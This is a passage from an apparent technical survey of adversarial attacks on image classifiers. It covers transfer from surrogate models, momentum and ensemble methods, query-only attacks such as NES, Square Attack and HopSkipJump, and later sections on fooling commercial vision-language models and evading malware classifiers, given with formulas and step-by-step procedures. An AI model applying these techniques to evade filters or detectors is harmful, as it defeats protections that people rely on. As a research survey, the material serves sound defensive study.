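Several groups before Demontis and colleagues had suggested a more geometric explanation, that attacks transfer because models learn decision boundaries that cross or lie close together in the directions attackers use. This partly restates alignment, since a boundary's orientation follows from the gradient. But the boundary's position also matters, and the first-order formula leaves it out.

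Suppose the attacker's copy computes 2a + b − 3.4. Its gradient has the same direction as the target's, so the cosine is 1, but it gives the blocked item a score of only 0.1. The smallest change that fools the copy lowers the score by just over 0.1. This leaves the target's score at almost 0.4, so the target still blocks the item. If the attacker uses the whole budget of 0.3, the item passes. The two boundaries therefore need to be in nearly the same place if an attack stops at the copy's boundary, but not if it goes well past it.

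*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) points out that if the copy gives the same output as the target for every input, any change to the input that fools the copy also fools the target, even if the two networks represent the input differently inside. A change made directly to the copy's internal representation would usually fail on the target.

### Attacks from robust models

Adversarial training is a defence in which developers train a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. The resulting "robust" model relies less on non-robust features. *Defense That Attacks*, published in December 2025, found that robust models still make good copies for an attacker, which suggests that transfer does not depend only on non-robust features.

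The experiment used four small network designs as copies and eight larger ones as targets, each in a standard and a robust version. The designs included convolutional networks and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. The attacks altered 2,000 ImageNet photographs by up to 16 steps on the 255-step scale. The table shows the targets' average accuracy before and after the attacks, and the share of their original accuracy lost.

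| Copy | Target | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 58% |
| Standard | Robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Robust | Standard | 78.3% | 26.6% | 66% |
| Robust | Robust | 64.3% | 13.2% | 80% |

*Defense That Attacks* compares only the accuracies after the attack, which exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of target because the robust ones were less accurate before it. Attacks made on robust copies lower the accuracy of both kinds by about the same amount, 51 or 52 percentage points. Measured this way, attacks made on robust copies still work better than those made on standard copies, and far better when the target is robust.

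These results rule out the simplest version of the shared-features account but fit a broader version well. An attacker who works from a robust copy has to alter features that robust models use, and standard models use many of those features too, so the attack works on both. An attacker who works from a standard copy can rely on non-robust features, which a robust target largely ignores. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that the two kinds of feature overlap. A standard model might respond strongly to a small part of a robust feature, such as a dog's nose, rather than to a texture that means nothing to people.

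Alignment alone cannot explain the gap between standard-to-robust and robust-to-standard attacks, because the cosine between two gradients is the same whichever model is the copy. The designs were not the same in both roles, but that alone probably doesn't explain a gap between 25% and 66%. Smoothness and the size of the target's gradients can make transfer easier in one direction, because adversarial training makes a model smoother and less sensitive to small changes.

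*Defense That Attacks* bases its explanation on maps of the parts of an image that influence a model's answer, and did not measure gradients. In one example, the robust network responds to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the standard one responds to feather texture and background. Zhang and colleagues' measurements are better evidence of the mechanism, though they used smaller images. They found that light adversarial training made the copy smoother and raised the cosine similarity between its gradients and a robust target's from 0.131 to 0.178. The similarity with a standard target barely changed, from 0.141 to 0.139.

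As Zhang and colleagues increased the size of the changes used in adversarial training, transfer improved at first and then declined. It declined because the copies were already about as smooth as they could get, while their gradients grew less similar to the target's. This result partly contradicts Demontis and colleagues' advice to choose strongly regularised copies. It also limits what *Defense That Attacks* can show, because its robust models had trained on changes of only 2 steps out of 255 and its attacks were eight times that size. Light robust training should help the attacker most under those conditions.

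When the copy and the target have closely matched designs, a standard copy can produce stronger attacks than a robust one. Attacks made on the standard DenseNet-121 reduced the accuracy of the standard DenseNet-201, a larger network of the same design, to 8.45%, while those made on the robust DenseNet-121 reduced it to 11.95%. The standard copy also produced stronger attacks in two other closely matched pairs.

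*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) studied detectors that try to recognise AI-generated or manipulated images of people. For one attack, transfer depended more on whether the copy and the target shared a basic network design, and for another, more on whether they had been trained on the same data. A low transfer rate is therefore not by itself evidence that the target is robust, because the attacker may have chosen an unsuitable copy.

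## Making modifications that transfer and keep the input usable

An attacker can fit a change too closely to the copy. Each step makes the copy more wrong, but some steps exploit quirks that the target does not share. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, call this overfitting, the term for when a model learns accidental features of its training data. They altered 1,000 photographs to attack Inception v3, an image network, then sent them to three other networks. All the networks had classified the originals correctly, and each colour value could change by up to 16 on a 255-point scale.

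| Method | Inception v3 (the copy) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Ten small steps | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Ten small steps with momentum | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

The first row shows the fast gradient sign method. Splitting the change into ten smaller steps raised the attack's success rate to 100% on the copy but lowered it on every other model tested. Dong and colleagues repeated the test with each of the four networks as the copy, and the extra steps lowered transfer in 10 of the 12 pairings.

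The problem extends beyond photographs to sensor data shared between vehicles. In *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that changes fitted to one perception model transferred poorly to models with a different backbone (the part that extracts features).

### Projected gradient descent

The method in the second row repeats the fast gradient sign method with a smaller step α:

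x_(t+1) = Clip_ε { x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ J(x_t, y)) }.

J is the copy's loss, and the attacker recalculates its gradient after every step. Clip_ε moves any feature that is more than ε from its original value back to the nearest permitted value. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* (2020) uses the name "projected gradient descent" only for the version that starts from a random point near the input, though many papers use it for both versions.

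On the small filter, which blocks an item when 2a + b − 3 is above zero, the extra steps make no difference. Four steps of 0.05 move the blocked item from (1.5, 0.5) to (1.3, 0.3), and so does a single step of 0.2, because the signs of a linear model's gradient never change. In a neural network, the signs change as the input moves. Following those changes makes the attack stronger on the copy, but it also leads to inputs that only the copy misclassifies.

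### Momentum

Dong and colleagues' remedy is to remember earlier gradients:

g_(t+1) = μ · g_t + ∇ₓ J(x_t, y) / ‖∇ₓ J(x_t, y)‖₁,

x_(t+1) = Clip_ε { x_t + α · sign(g_(t+1)) }.

The bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by this sum stops a step with a very large gradient from outweighing the rest. The number μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep at each new step. Transfer peaked at about μ = 1, where every earlier gradient keeps its full weight.

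Suppose the attacker's copy of the filter has a small ripple in its loss. At the blocked item its scaled gradient is (−0.6, −0.4), but after one step of 0.1 it is (−0.7, 0.3). Without momentum, the attacker lowers b and then raises it, ending at (1.3, 0.5), which the target scores at 0.1 and blocks. With momentum at μ = 1, the second step follows the sum of the two gradients, (−1.3, −0.1), so both features fall again and the item ends at (1.3, 0.3), which the target scores at −0.1 and lets through.

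Dong and colleagues measured the angle between successive steps and found that momentum kept the direction steadier. They also note that momentum may improve transfer simply by making the total change larger, whatever its direction, because steady steps add up even when no single pixel exceeds its limit.

### Random transformations of the input

Another remedy is to look for a change that still works after the image has moved or shrunk a little. The attacker maximises an average over random transformations T:

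maximise E_T [ J(T(x′), y) ], with no feature of x′ more than ε from x.

At each step, the attacker randomly picks one or more transformations, calculates the copy's gradient through each and averages the results. The Diverse Inputs Method, an early example, randomly resizes the image and pads it to a fixed size. A pattern that fools the copy only at particular pixels loses its effect when the image is resized and shifted, so the average gradient favours patterns that do not depend on exact position.

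### Several copies at once

An attacker with several copies can look for a change that fools all of them. For a targeted attack, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, wrote this as

minimise −log( Σᵢ αᵢ · pᵢ(x′) ) + λ · d(x, x′),

where pᵢ(x′) is copy i's confidence in the class the attacker wants, the weights αᵢ add up to 1, and d measures the size of the change. In their experiments they set λ to zero and controlled the size through the step length instead.

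Averaging copies of the filter helps because their errors can cancel. If two copies have weights (3, −1) and (1, 3), each has a cosine of 0.71 with the target's weights (2, 1). An attacker with a Euclidean budget of 0.3 needs 0.75, so an attack from either copy fails. The average of the two copies is (2, 1), which matches the target exactly. The errors of real copies never cancel so completely, and averaging doesn't remove any error the copies share.

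Dong and colleagues compared combining the copies' losses, confidences or logits (the raw class scores from which a network calculates confidences). Combining logits worked best in every test. When ResNet-152 was the target and the other three networks were the copies, momentum attacks succeeded 69.6% of the time with combined logits, 67.0% with confidences and 65.2% with losses, compared with 35.6% to 50.6% using a single copy. Against targets with a strong form of adversarial training, attacks succeeded only 23.3% to 40.3% of the time, even with six copies.

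### Going well past the boundary

A minimum-distance attack stops as soon as the copy errs. A maximum-confidence attack spends the whole budget on making the copy as wrong as possible. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, give the standard definition that separates them. If h_i(x) is the model's score for class i and t is the class the attacker wants, let

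f_t(x) = max_(i≠t) h_i(x) − h_t(x).

The model chooses t when f_t(x) is below zero. An attacker who wants a margin κ continues until f_t(x) is below −κ.

The margin covers disagreement between the copy and the target. For example, the earlier copy that computes 2a + b − 3.4 needs a margin of 0.4. A real attacker does not know how large the disagreement is, so they use the whole budget.

Liu and colleagues found the same in tests on ImageNet networks. They measured the typical change per colour value (the root mean square) on the 255-step scale. Images with a typical change below 2 fooled the copy but transferred poorly. At about 23, the targets labelled only 5% to 39% of the images correctly, depending on the pair of copy and target. In a map of the inputs around one photograph, they also found a small pocket in which only VGG-16 misclassified the image. A minimum-distance attack can easily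 stop inside such a pocket. However, a large margin makes the change more visible. A typical change of 23 would exceed the limit of 16 per colour value that Dong and colleagues used.

### Why a chosen wrong answer transfers less well

Liu and colleagues tried targeted attacks between the same networks, with the same typical change of about 23. The target network gave the chosen class for at most 4% of the images, and larger changes did not help.

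The maps by Liu and colleagues suggest why targeted attacks transfer less well than untargeted ones. The boundary of the correct class was in nearly the same place across the networks, but the classes beyond it differed. An untargeted attack only has to move the input out of the correct region, whereas a targeted one has to move it into a particular region, which may be small or in a different place in the target model. Moving in a single direction also reaches few classes. In the mapped planes, each of which contained the copy's gradient direction, no network assigned more than 21 of the 1,000 possible labels.

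Attacking four copies together raised the rate to between 11% and 46%, with a typical change to the input of about 30. The three highest rates were on ResNet targets, probably because the four copies then included two other ResNets. The lowest was on GoogLeNet, which had no closely related model among the copies.

Liu and colleagues then sent images to Clarifai, a company whose image classifier they had not queried to build their copies. The classifier used its own training data and set of labels, which made it a harder target than the digit classifiers that Papernot and colleagues had trained through companies' services.

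| Targeted images made with | Labels unrelated to the true class | Labels close to the chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 alone | 57% | 2% |
| Four copies | 76% | 18% |

In one case, the researchers altered a photograph of a dog sled to look like a rosehip, and Clarifai returned "cherry", "branch" and "fruit". The 18% success rate was the first published success of its kind against a commercial classifier, but it comes from only 100 images, and the researchers judged by eye whether a label was close. The images made with four copies were also changed more than those made with VGG-16 (31 against 24), so the number of copies may not explain the whole gain.

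### Comparing the methods under equal conditions

Researchers have since published well over a hundred transfer attacks, usually with a table showing that the new method outperforms earlier ones. Wang, Ge and colleagues (February 2026) reran them under the same conditions in a review and benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. Most attacks used a ResNet-50 as the copy and modified 1,000 photographs over ten rounds, changing each pixel value by at most 16 steps out of 255. The targets were eight ordinary networks and five defended systems.

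Wang and colleagues' published averages include the ResNet-50 itself, which nearly every method fools. The averages below leave it out.

| Attack | Seven other ordinary networks | Five defended systems |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 29% | 29% |
| Ten small steps | 20% | 25% |
| Momentum | 34% | 32% |
| Momentum with random resizing and padding | 51% | 38% |
| Momentum with variance tuning | 55% | 41% |
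| MEF, which seeks flat regions of the loss | 87% | 60% |
| DRA, which retrains the copy | 88% | 82% |
| OPS, which combines many transformations with random noise | 96% | 82% |

Variance tuning corrects each gradient using the average gradient at nearby points. In a flat region, where the loss stays high throughout, the attack still works on a target that differs slightly from the copy.

As in the early findings, repeated steps alone transfer worst, and momentum and random transformations help. The success of the weaker methods depends heavily on the target's design. Momentum fooled VGG-16 57.9% of the time but ViT, a vision transformer, only 14.5%. OPS fooled ViT 90.6% of the time.

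Error rates for defended systems can overstate an attack's effect. The adversarially trained target mislabelled 39.7% of the images made with plain repeated steps and 40.6% of those made with momentum. The rate hardly changed with the attack, so the target would probably have made most of these mistakes anyway.

Several methods presented as improvements did worse than existing ones. AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM did much worse than the older variance tuning, and AI-FGTM did not even match plain momentum. Some transformation methods did worse than random resizing and padding. Wang and colleagues attribute the claims of improvement to unfair comparisons, since some papers tested a new transformation only against attacks that used none.

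Two of the benchmark's conclusions also conflict with its results. Wang and colleagues write that attacks that adjust the weight of each copy, or correct for differences between the copies' gradients, beat simple averaging. With four convolutional copies, simple averaging fooled four vision transformers 54% of the time on average, while the four methods they cite fooled them between 40% and 55% of the time. A method that samples many variants of a copy reached 71%, so variety among the copies seems to matter more than how the attacker weights them.

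They also conclude that transformations designed for targeted attacks generally beat those designed for untargeted ones. The best targeted design, Everywhere Attack, produced the chosen class 54% of the time on the seven other ordinary networks. But L2T, an untargeted design that learns which transformations to combine, reached 78% when they gave it a targeted goal. That is far above the 4% that Liu and colleagues achieved with one copy, although the attacks in this test ran for 300 rounds. Against the adversarially trained target, L2T succeeded only 0.2% of the time. OPS succeeded against that target 45.2% of the time, yet averaged only 24% on the undefended networks. This reversal is odd enough that someone should repeat the test before relying on the result.

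Even under "equal conditions", ten rounds can involve very different amounts of computation, because some methods calculate one gradient per round and others many. Wang and colleagues ask future papers to report how much computation each attack uses. They also recommend saving altered images as ordinary picture files before testing them, since an attack may depend on fractions of a colour step that such files cannot store.

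### Commercial models that describe images

Recent tests have moved from classifiers to vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in words. *PDA* (2026) tests a defence by altering images using LLaVA, an open model, and sending them to GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, keeping the pictures and prompts fixed. The defence improved all three models' accuracy, so the transferred images had evidently been causing errors.

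*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that direct transfer was less effective against the commercial models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4 than against open models, and attributes this to a larger gap between copy and target. Its tests on the commercial models therefore gave every attack an ensemble of copies and random transformations. The comparison between attacks is fair, but the attacker in these tests is better equipped than in the tests on open models.

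The highest figure, a claimed success rate above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, comes from the title of a paper cited in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026). That rate depends on how success is defined, because a model's description of an image can be partly wrong. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tested altered images on GPT, Gemini and Claude models through their normal browser interfaces. All three described an altered image of a panda as a dog. For an image of a bird altered to resemble scissors, the descriptions only shifted towards metallic or scissor-like features. These are chosen examples, so they show that current products can misread such images but not how often.

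### When the input is not an image

An attacker can change any pixel in an image independently and still have an image. For a program or an email, however, the attack may compute a set of feature values that no real object has. Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish the problem space, which contains the objects, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers a model computes with. A function φ maps an object z to its features x = φ(z). For software, φ usually cannot be inverted, so the attacker cannot convert the desired features directly into a working program.

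Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that anyone designing or judging such an attack should specify:

- Available transformations are the changes the attacker can make to the object. In software, for example, it may be safe to add parts but not to remove them.
- Preserved semantics means that the object still does its job. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so in practice researchers run a set of tests on both.
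- Plausibility means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it, which usually takes a person to check.
- Robustness to preprocessing means that the change survives whatever happens before classification, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

Meeting these conditions brings unplanned changes with it. A piece of code added for the sake of one feature may need other code in order to run, and that code has features too. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features, η. If T is the sequence of changes to the object and δ is the change the attacker wanted, the model receives

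φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η.

In the small filter, lowering both features of the blocked item by 0.2 gives a score of −0.1. If the only real object close to that point has b higher by 0.15, it scores 0.05 and the filter blocks it. If the attacker had aimed to lower both features by 0.3, the score would be −0.25, or −0.1 after the same side effect, and the item would pass. A margin therefore protects against side effects as well as differences between copy and target. Side effects can also help the attacker by chance, but they are usually impossible to calculate in advance.

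Pierazzi and colleagues prove two conditions that connect feature space to real objects. An attack on a real object can exist only if there is an attack in feature space that respects the constraints on real objects. This condition is not sufficient, because there may be no real object with the altered features. It becomes sufficient if the attacker can also make any permitted feature change in a real object. Images come close to meeting this second condition and software generally does not, so a transfer rate measured on feature lists is at best an upper estimate for programs. Sethi and Kantardzic's spam results have this weakness.

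Preserving meaning is a more pressing problem with text. Swapping a word for a synonym can change what a sentence means, and even a sentence that keeps its meaning may read strangely enough to give the attack away. Wang and colleagues note in their review that attacks have nevertheless transferred between language models.

These constraints make an attack harder but not impossible. Using about 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade a malware classifier and a hardened version of it while meeting all four conditions, typically within minutes per app. The experiment shows that usable modifications exist, but because the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, it doesn't show that they transfer. By their count, only about 40 of the more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning in the preceding six years dealt with malware, and many of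 those worked only in feature space.

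## Attacks that query the target without a copy

An attacker who can send enough queries does not need a copy of the target. They can alter an input slightly, see how the target's answer changes, and use that to choose the next alteration. Because they test each alteration on the target itself, the attack does not have to transfer from another model, but every input they alter needs new queries.

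### One pixel at a time

If the target returns scores, the attacker can measure its gradient with finite differences. They raise one feature by a small amount h, lower it by the same amount, and divide the difference between the two scores by 2h:

∂F/∂xᵢ ≈ ( F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h.

F is the target's score and eᵢ is a step of one unit in feature i alone. For example, the small filter computes 2a + b − 3, and the blocked item is (1.5, 0.5). With h = 0.1, raising and lowering a by h gives scores of 0.7 and 0.3, and doing the same to b gives 0.6 and 0.4, so the slopes are 2 and 1. Researchers call this zeroth-order estimation because it uses only the function's values, not its derivatives.

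Estimating the gradient one input value at a time takes two queries per value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one full estimate takes 301,056 queries. At the commercial price that Ilyas and colleagues reported, those queries would cost about $720. An attack that takes many small steps needs a new estimate at each step.

Chen and colleagues' attack, ZOO, made the method usable on large images by estimating the slopes for a small batch of pixels at a time instead of the whole gradient. It changes those pixels and then moves on to another batch, starting with the most important pixels.

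### Natural evolution strategies

Ilyas and colleagues reduced the cost much further by measuring slopes along random directions that change every pixel at once. This method, natural evolution strategies (NES), draws n directions uᵢ, each with a normally distributed random number for every pixel, and queries one point on either side of the image along each direction:

∇̂F(x) = (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [ F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ) ] · uᵢ.

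The number σ sets how far the points are from the image. Directions in which the score rises steeply get large weights in the sum, so the total tends to point along the true gradient.

Suppose the two directions on the small filter are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with σ = 0.1. The first gives scores of 0.8 and 0.2, a slope of 3. The second gives 0.6 and 0.4, a slope of 1. The average of 3 · (1, 1) and 1 · (1, −1) is (2, 1), which equals the filter's weights. For an image, the attacker draws far fewer directions than there are pixels, so each estimate captures only a small part of the gradient. The attacker still uses these estimates in projected gradient descent, drawing new directions at every step.

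Ilyas and colleagues tested this on Inception v3 with 1,000 photographs and ε = 0.05, choosing a random wrong class as the target for each photograph. The attack succeeded 99.2% of the time and used a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number needed to estimate one full gradient of the same network by finite differences.

They also adapted the attack to targets that return less information. An attacker who sees only the top class and its confidence can't measure the confidence in a wrong class that isn't yet on top. The adapted attack therefore starts from a picture of the wrong class and moves it towards the original in stages, raising the confidence in that class at each stage. This took a median of 49,624 queries.

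When the target returns only labels, the attacker can build a substitute for the score by adding random noise to the image many times and counting how often the label stays the same. This works because an image far inside a class's region keeps its label more often than one near the edge. The number of queries rose to 2.7 million. Ilyas and colleagues also carried out a targeted attack on Google's Cloud Vision service, which returned up to ten classes with its own kind of confidence values.

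### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of estimating gradients. It makes a random change to the input and keeps the change only if it helps the attack.

1. The attacker covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour in each stripe by the full ε.
2. They pick a square at a random position and set the change for each colour in it to +ε or −ε at random.
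3. They query the target. If the correct class's lead over its strongest rival has shrunk, they keep the square. If not, they undo it.
4. They repeat this with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

On a 224 by 224 image, the squares shrink from 50 pixels a side to 3 over 10,000 queries. Nearly every pixel stays at the limit of its permitted change during the attack, as in the fast gradient sign method. On the small filter with ε = 0.2, an attacker might start at (1.7, 0.3), which scores 0.7. Raising b to 0.7 increases the score to 1.1, so they undo the change. Lowering a to 1.3 then reduces the score to −0.1, and the item passes.

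Squares work better than scattered pixels because convolutional networks apply their filters to small patches, and a square covers more whole patches. Against a ResNet-50, the attack took 73 queries on average, compared with 401 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels, each with its own random sign.

On VGG-16 the median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the images. Some of the attack's success therefore comes from the network's weakness to stripes rather than from the search.

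Random search can also beat white-box attacks when a model's gradients are misleading. Some defences leave the decision boundary close to the input but make the gradient useless for finding it, which researchers call gradient masking. On a digit-recognition network trained to resist a different kind of change, a white-box attack using projected gradient descent with 100 random restarts reduced accuracy to 36.0%. Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced it to 2.4% with one run of their random-search attack, under the same limit on the change.

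### The Boundary Attack

An attacker who sees only the predicted label learns nothing from small changes to an input until it crosses the decision boundary. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, solved this by starting on the other side of the boundary. An untargeted attack starts from random noise that the target misclassifies, and a targeted attack starts from a picture of the chosen class. The attacker then moves this starting input towards the original image.

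1. They take a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original, and query the target.
2. If the label is still wrong, they take a small step towards the original and query again.
3. If the label is still wrong, they keep the new position. If not, they return to the previous one.

The attacker adjusts the step size during the attack. Close to a nearly flat boundary, about half the sideways steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the steps are too large.

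After enough steps, the changes were about as small as those from good white-box attacks. Against a ResNet-50, however, the search took an average of 1.2 million queries to converge, compared with 44 passes through the network for DeepFool, an efficient white-box method. An attacker who only wants a change that people will hardly notice can stop much sooner. In one example, after about 10,000 queries, the picture looked like a cat but the network still labelled it a Dalmatian.

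Brendel and colleagues also used the attack on two of Clarifai's commercial models, which identify brands and celebrities, and ignored the confidence values the models returned. These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks, and some of the altered pictures had slightly visible noise. The researchers picked the samples themselves and reported no success rate.

### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards every step that gives the correct label. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) pointed out that these failed steps also show where the boundary lies. Its attack also starts from a misclassified input, but each round has three parts.

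First, the attacker does a binary search along the line to the original and stops on the boundary, just inside the misclassified region. Next, they query B points at a small distance r in random directions u_b and average the directions, counting each as positive if the target still errs (φ = 1) and negative if it doesn't (φ = −1):

v = (1/B) · Σ φ(x_t + r·u_b) · u_b.

This average points roughly straight away from the boundary. Finally, the attacker moves the input in that direction, halving the step until the target misclassifies the result. The next round starts from that misclassified input.

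Suppose the sender of the blocked item (1.5, 0.5) starts from an accepted item at (0.5, 0.5). The binary search finds the boundary at (1.25, 0.5), a distance of 0.25 from the blocked item. The sender then tries a slight increase and a slight decrease in each feature. The filter blocks both increases and accepts both decreases, so the average points in the direction (−1, −1). A jump of 0.25 in that direction leads to about (1.07, 0.32), and a binary search back towards the blocked item ends at about (1.29, 0.41). The distance is now 0.224, the shortest possible to three decimals.

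Attacking an image takes many rounds, each with 100 or more random directions. After 1,000 queries against a ResNet-50, the median largest change to any colour value was 0.057 of the full range for Chen, Jordan and Wainwright's attack, compared with 0.262 for the Boundary Attack. They were concerned with the time queries take as well as their price. Google's image service then allowed 1,800 requests a minute, so 1,000 queries would take about half a minute, and the 1.2 million queries of a full Boundary Attack would take about 11 hours.

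*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, a 2026 paper on label-only attacks, reports that methods like HopSkipJump still use their queries mainly to estimate directions. A second family of attacks searches for the direction from the original input in which the boundary is nearest. Measuring the distance along each direction takes a binary search, but *ADBA* (2024) shows that an attacker can compare two directions without one. The attacker tries both directions at the same distance, and if only one fools the target, that one is better. At a distance of 0.24 from the blocked item, lowering a alone gives a score of 0.02 and fails, while lowering both features equally gives −0.01 and passes, so two queries are enough to show that the second direction is better.

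### Queries, limits and success rates

The table covers ImageNet networks, with the change measured by the max norm as a fraction of the full pixel range. The HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack results are median changes after a fixed number of queries, so half the images needed no larger change.

| Attack | Access | Target | Goal | ε | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | All scores | Inception v3 | Targeted | 0.05 | 11,550 (median) | 99.2% |
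| NES | Top score | Inception v3 | Targeted | 0.05 | 49,624 (median) | 93.6% |
| NES | Label | Inception v3 | Targeted | 0.05 | 2.7 million (median) | 90% |
| Square Attack | All scores | Inception v3 | Untargeted | 0.05 | 24 (median) | 99.7% |
| Square Attack | All scores | ResNet-50 | Untargeted | 0.05 | 11 (median) | 100% |
| Boundary Attack | Label | ResNet-50 | Untargeted | 0.030 | 20,000 | 50% |
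| HopSkipJump | Label | ResNet-50 | Untargeted | 0.057 | 1,000 | 50% |
| HopSkipJump | Label | ResNet-50 | Untargeted | 0.017 | 5,000 | 50% |
| HopSkipJump | Label | ResNet-50 | Targeted | 0.091 | 20,000 | 50% |

Much of the gap in query counts between NES and Square Attack comes from comparing targeted attacks with untargeted ones. Query counts for attacks that use the model's scores are also not directly comparable with those for attacks that use only its labels, so *RLGPA* (2026) leaves score-based attacks out of its query comparison.

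These figures date from 2018 and 2019. *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) compares several of the older attacks with its own method, CAC, on 100 photographs per target, with about 500 queries for each. The targets were a ResNet-50 and ViT-B, a vision transformer. GeoDA is another label-only attack that follows the boundary.

| Attack | Access | ResNet-50: success | ResNet-50: average change | ViT-B: success | ViT-B: average change |
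|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | Label | 100% | 0.153 | 100% | 0.165 |
| GeoDA | Label | 100% | 0.180 | 100% | 0.190 |
| HopSkipJump | Label | 100% | 0.361 | 100% | 0.563 |
| CAC | Scores | 100% | 0.122 | 100% | 0.144 |
| Square Attack | Scores | 98% | 0.250 | 26% | 0.250 |

HopSkipJump's 100% success rate means little, because the attack starts from a misclassified image and any distance counts as success. An average change of 0.361 would ruin most photographs. The reported sizes of the changes are also doubtful, because Chistyakova and Pautov set Square Attack's limit to 32 steps out of 255, or 0.125, but list its changes as 0.250. The order of the methods is therefore safer to use than the values.

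Square Attack fooled a ViT-B trained on CIFAR-10 85% of the time, so its 26% success rate on the ImageNet ViT-B does not mean that squares work only against convolutional networks. CAC was not the best attack on every measure. PAR, a label-only attack designed for transformers, made changes of smaller Euclidean length than CAC on the ImageNet ViT-B (39 against 49) and used fewer queries.

### Starting from a copy's gradient

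A hybrid attack takes its first guess from a copy and corrects it with queries. In the Biased Boundary Attack, an early example, the attacker tilts the random steps of the Boundary Attack towards the copy's gradient. This saves many queries if the copy resembles the target, but the attacker has to decide how much weight to give the copy's gradient. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, criticise earlier hybrids for setting this weight by experiment, which works badly when the copy's gradient is far off.

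Their own method measures the weight by querying the target. The attacker takes the copy's gradient and some random directions, makes them all perpendicular to one another, and tests how the target responds along each. This works even with the earlier copy of the small filter, whose weights, (1, −1), were too inaccurate to attack from on their own. With score access, the attacker finds that the target's score falls by 1 per unit along the copy's direction, (−1, 1), and by 3 along the other direction, (−1, −1). Multiplying each direction by its drop and adding the results gives (−4, −2), which is exactly the right direction.

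With labels, such measurements are expensive. A cheaper test uses a single query to find out whether the boundary gets nearer or farther when the attacker tilts the search in a given direction. Ma and colleagues calculate how well q such tests along random directions estimate the gradient of the distance to the boundary. For an input with d values, the expected cosine is close to

√( 2q / πd ).

For a 224 by 224 colour image, a gradient estimated from 200 queries has a cosine of only 0.029 with the target's true gradient. A copy whose gradient had a cosine of 0.141, the average that Zhang and colleagues measured between two CIFAR-10 networks, would be as useful as about 4,700 queries. But if the attacker treats the copy's gradient as one of 200 equally weighted directions, the formula for that case gives only 0.039, so following the copy alone would work better. Ma and colleagues therefore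 use a few extra queries to measure how good the copy's gradient is, and report that their attack needs fewer queries than 11 earlier methods.

Some hybrids rely less on the copy. Panebianco and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, use a local model only to find the parts of a picture that matter for the classification, then estimate the target's gradient in those parts. The two models have to rely on the same parts of the picture, but their gradients don't have to match. According to *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026), many hybrids still depend on transfer or on extra training before the attack.

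### Contract And Conquer

Chistyakova and Pautov's method, published in March 2026, is the first described here with a proof that it will succeed on a neural network under certain conditions. It trains a copy of the target for one input x and repeatedly corrects the copy.

1. The attacker draws 10,000 images from a separate collection, picks the 299 closest to x, and has the target label them. These images and x form the training set.
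2. They train a small copy on the set and use the momentum method to find an altered input z, within ε of x, that fools the copy.
3. They send z to the target. If it gives the same wrong answer as the copy, the attack has succeeded.
4. If not, they add z and the target's answer to the training set. They also shrink the search area, so that the next z must lie closer to this one than this one did to the one before, by a factor t. Then they return to step 2.

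The proof relies on the last two altered inputs getting closer together. Suppose the copy reproduces all the target's answers in its training set with a confidence margin of at least κ, and its output changes by at most γ per unit of change in the input. Once two successive inputs are less than κ/γ apart, the copy must give both the same label. The new one fools the copy, so that label is wrong. The copy also learned the target's answer for the previous one, so the target must have given the same wrong label. The attack must therefore have succeeded by round n − 1, where

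t^(n−1) · ε ≤ κ/γ.

The guarantee covers only the number of rounds, for one input at a time. It assumes that the copy fits every answer with the required margin, that γ stays bounded however often the attacker retrains, and that the attacker can fool the copy in every round, inside an ever smaller area. The last assumption cannot always be met. With ε = 0.1, for example, no permitted change gets the blocked item past the small filter, because the item's score cannot fall below 0.2. An attacker whose copies met the other conditions would therefore fail to fool one of them at some point. This means the proof cannot show in advance that a model is vulnerable. Chistyakova and Pautov say they want to weaken the last assumption.

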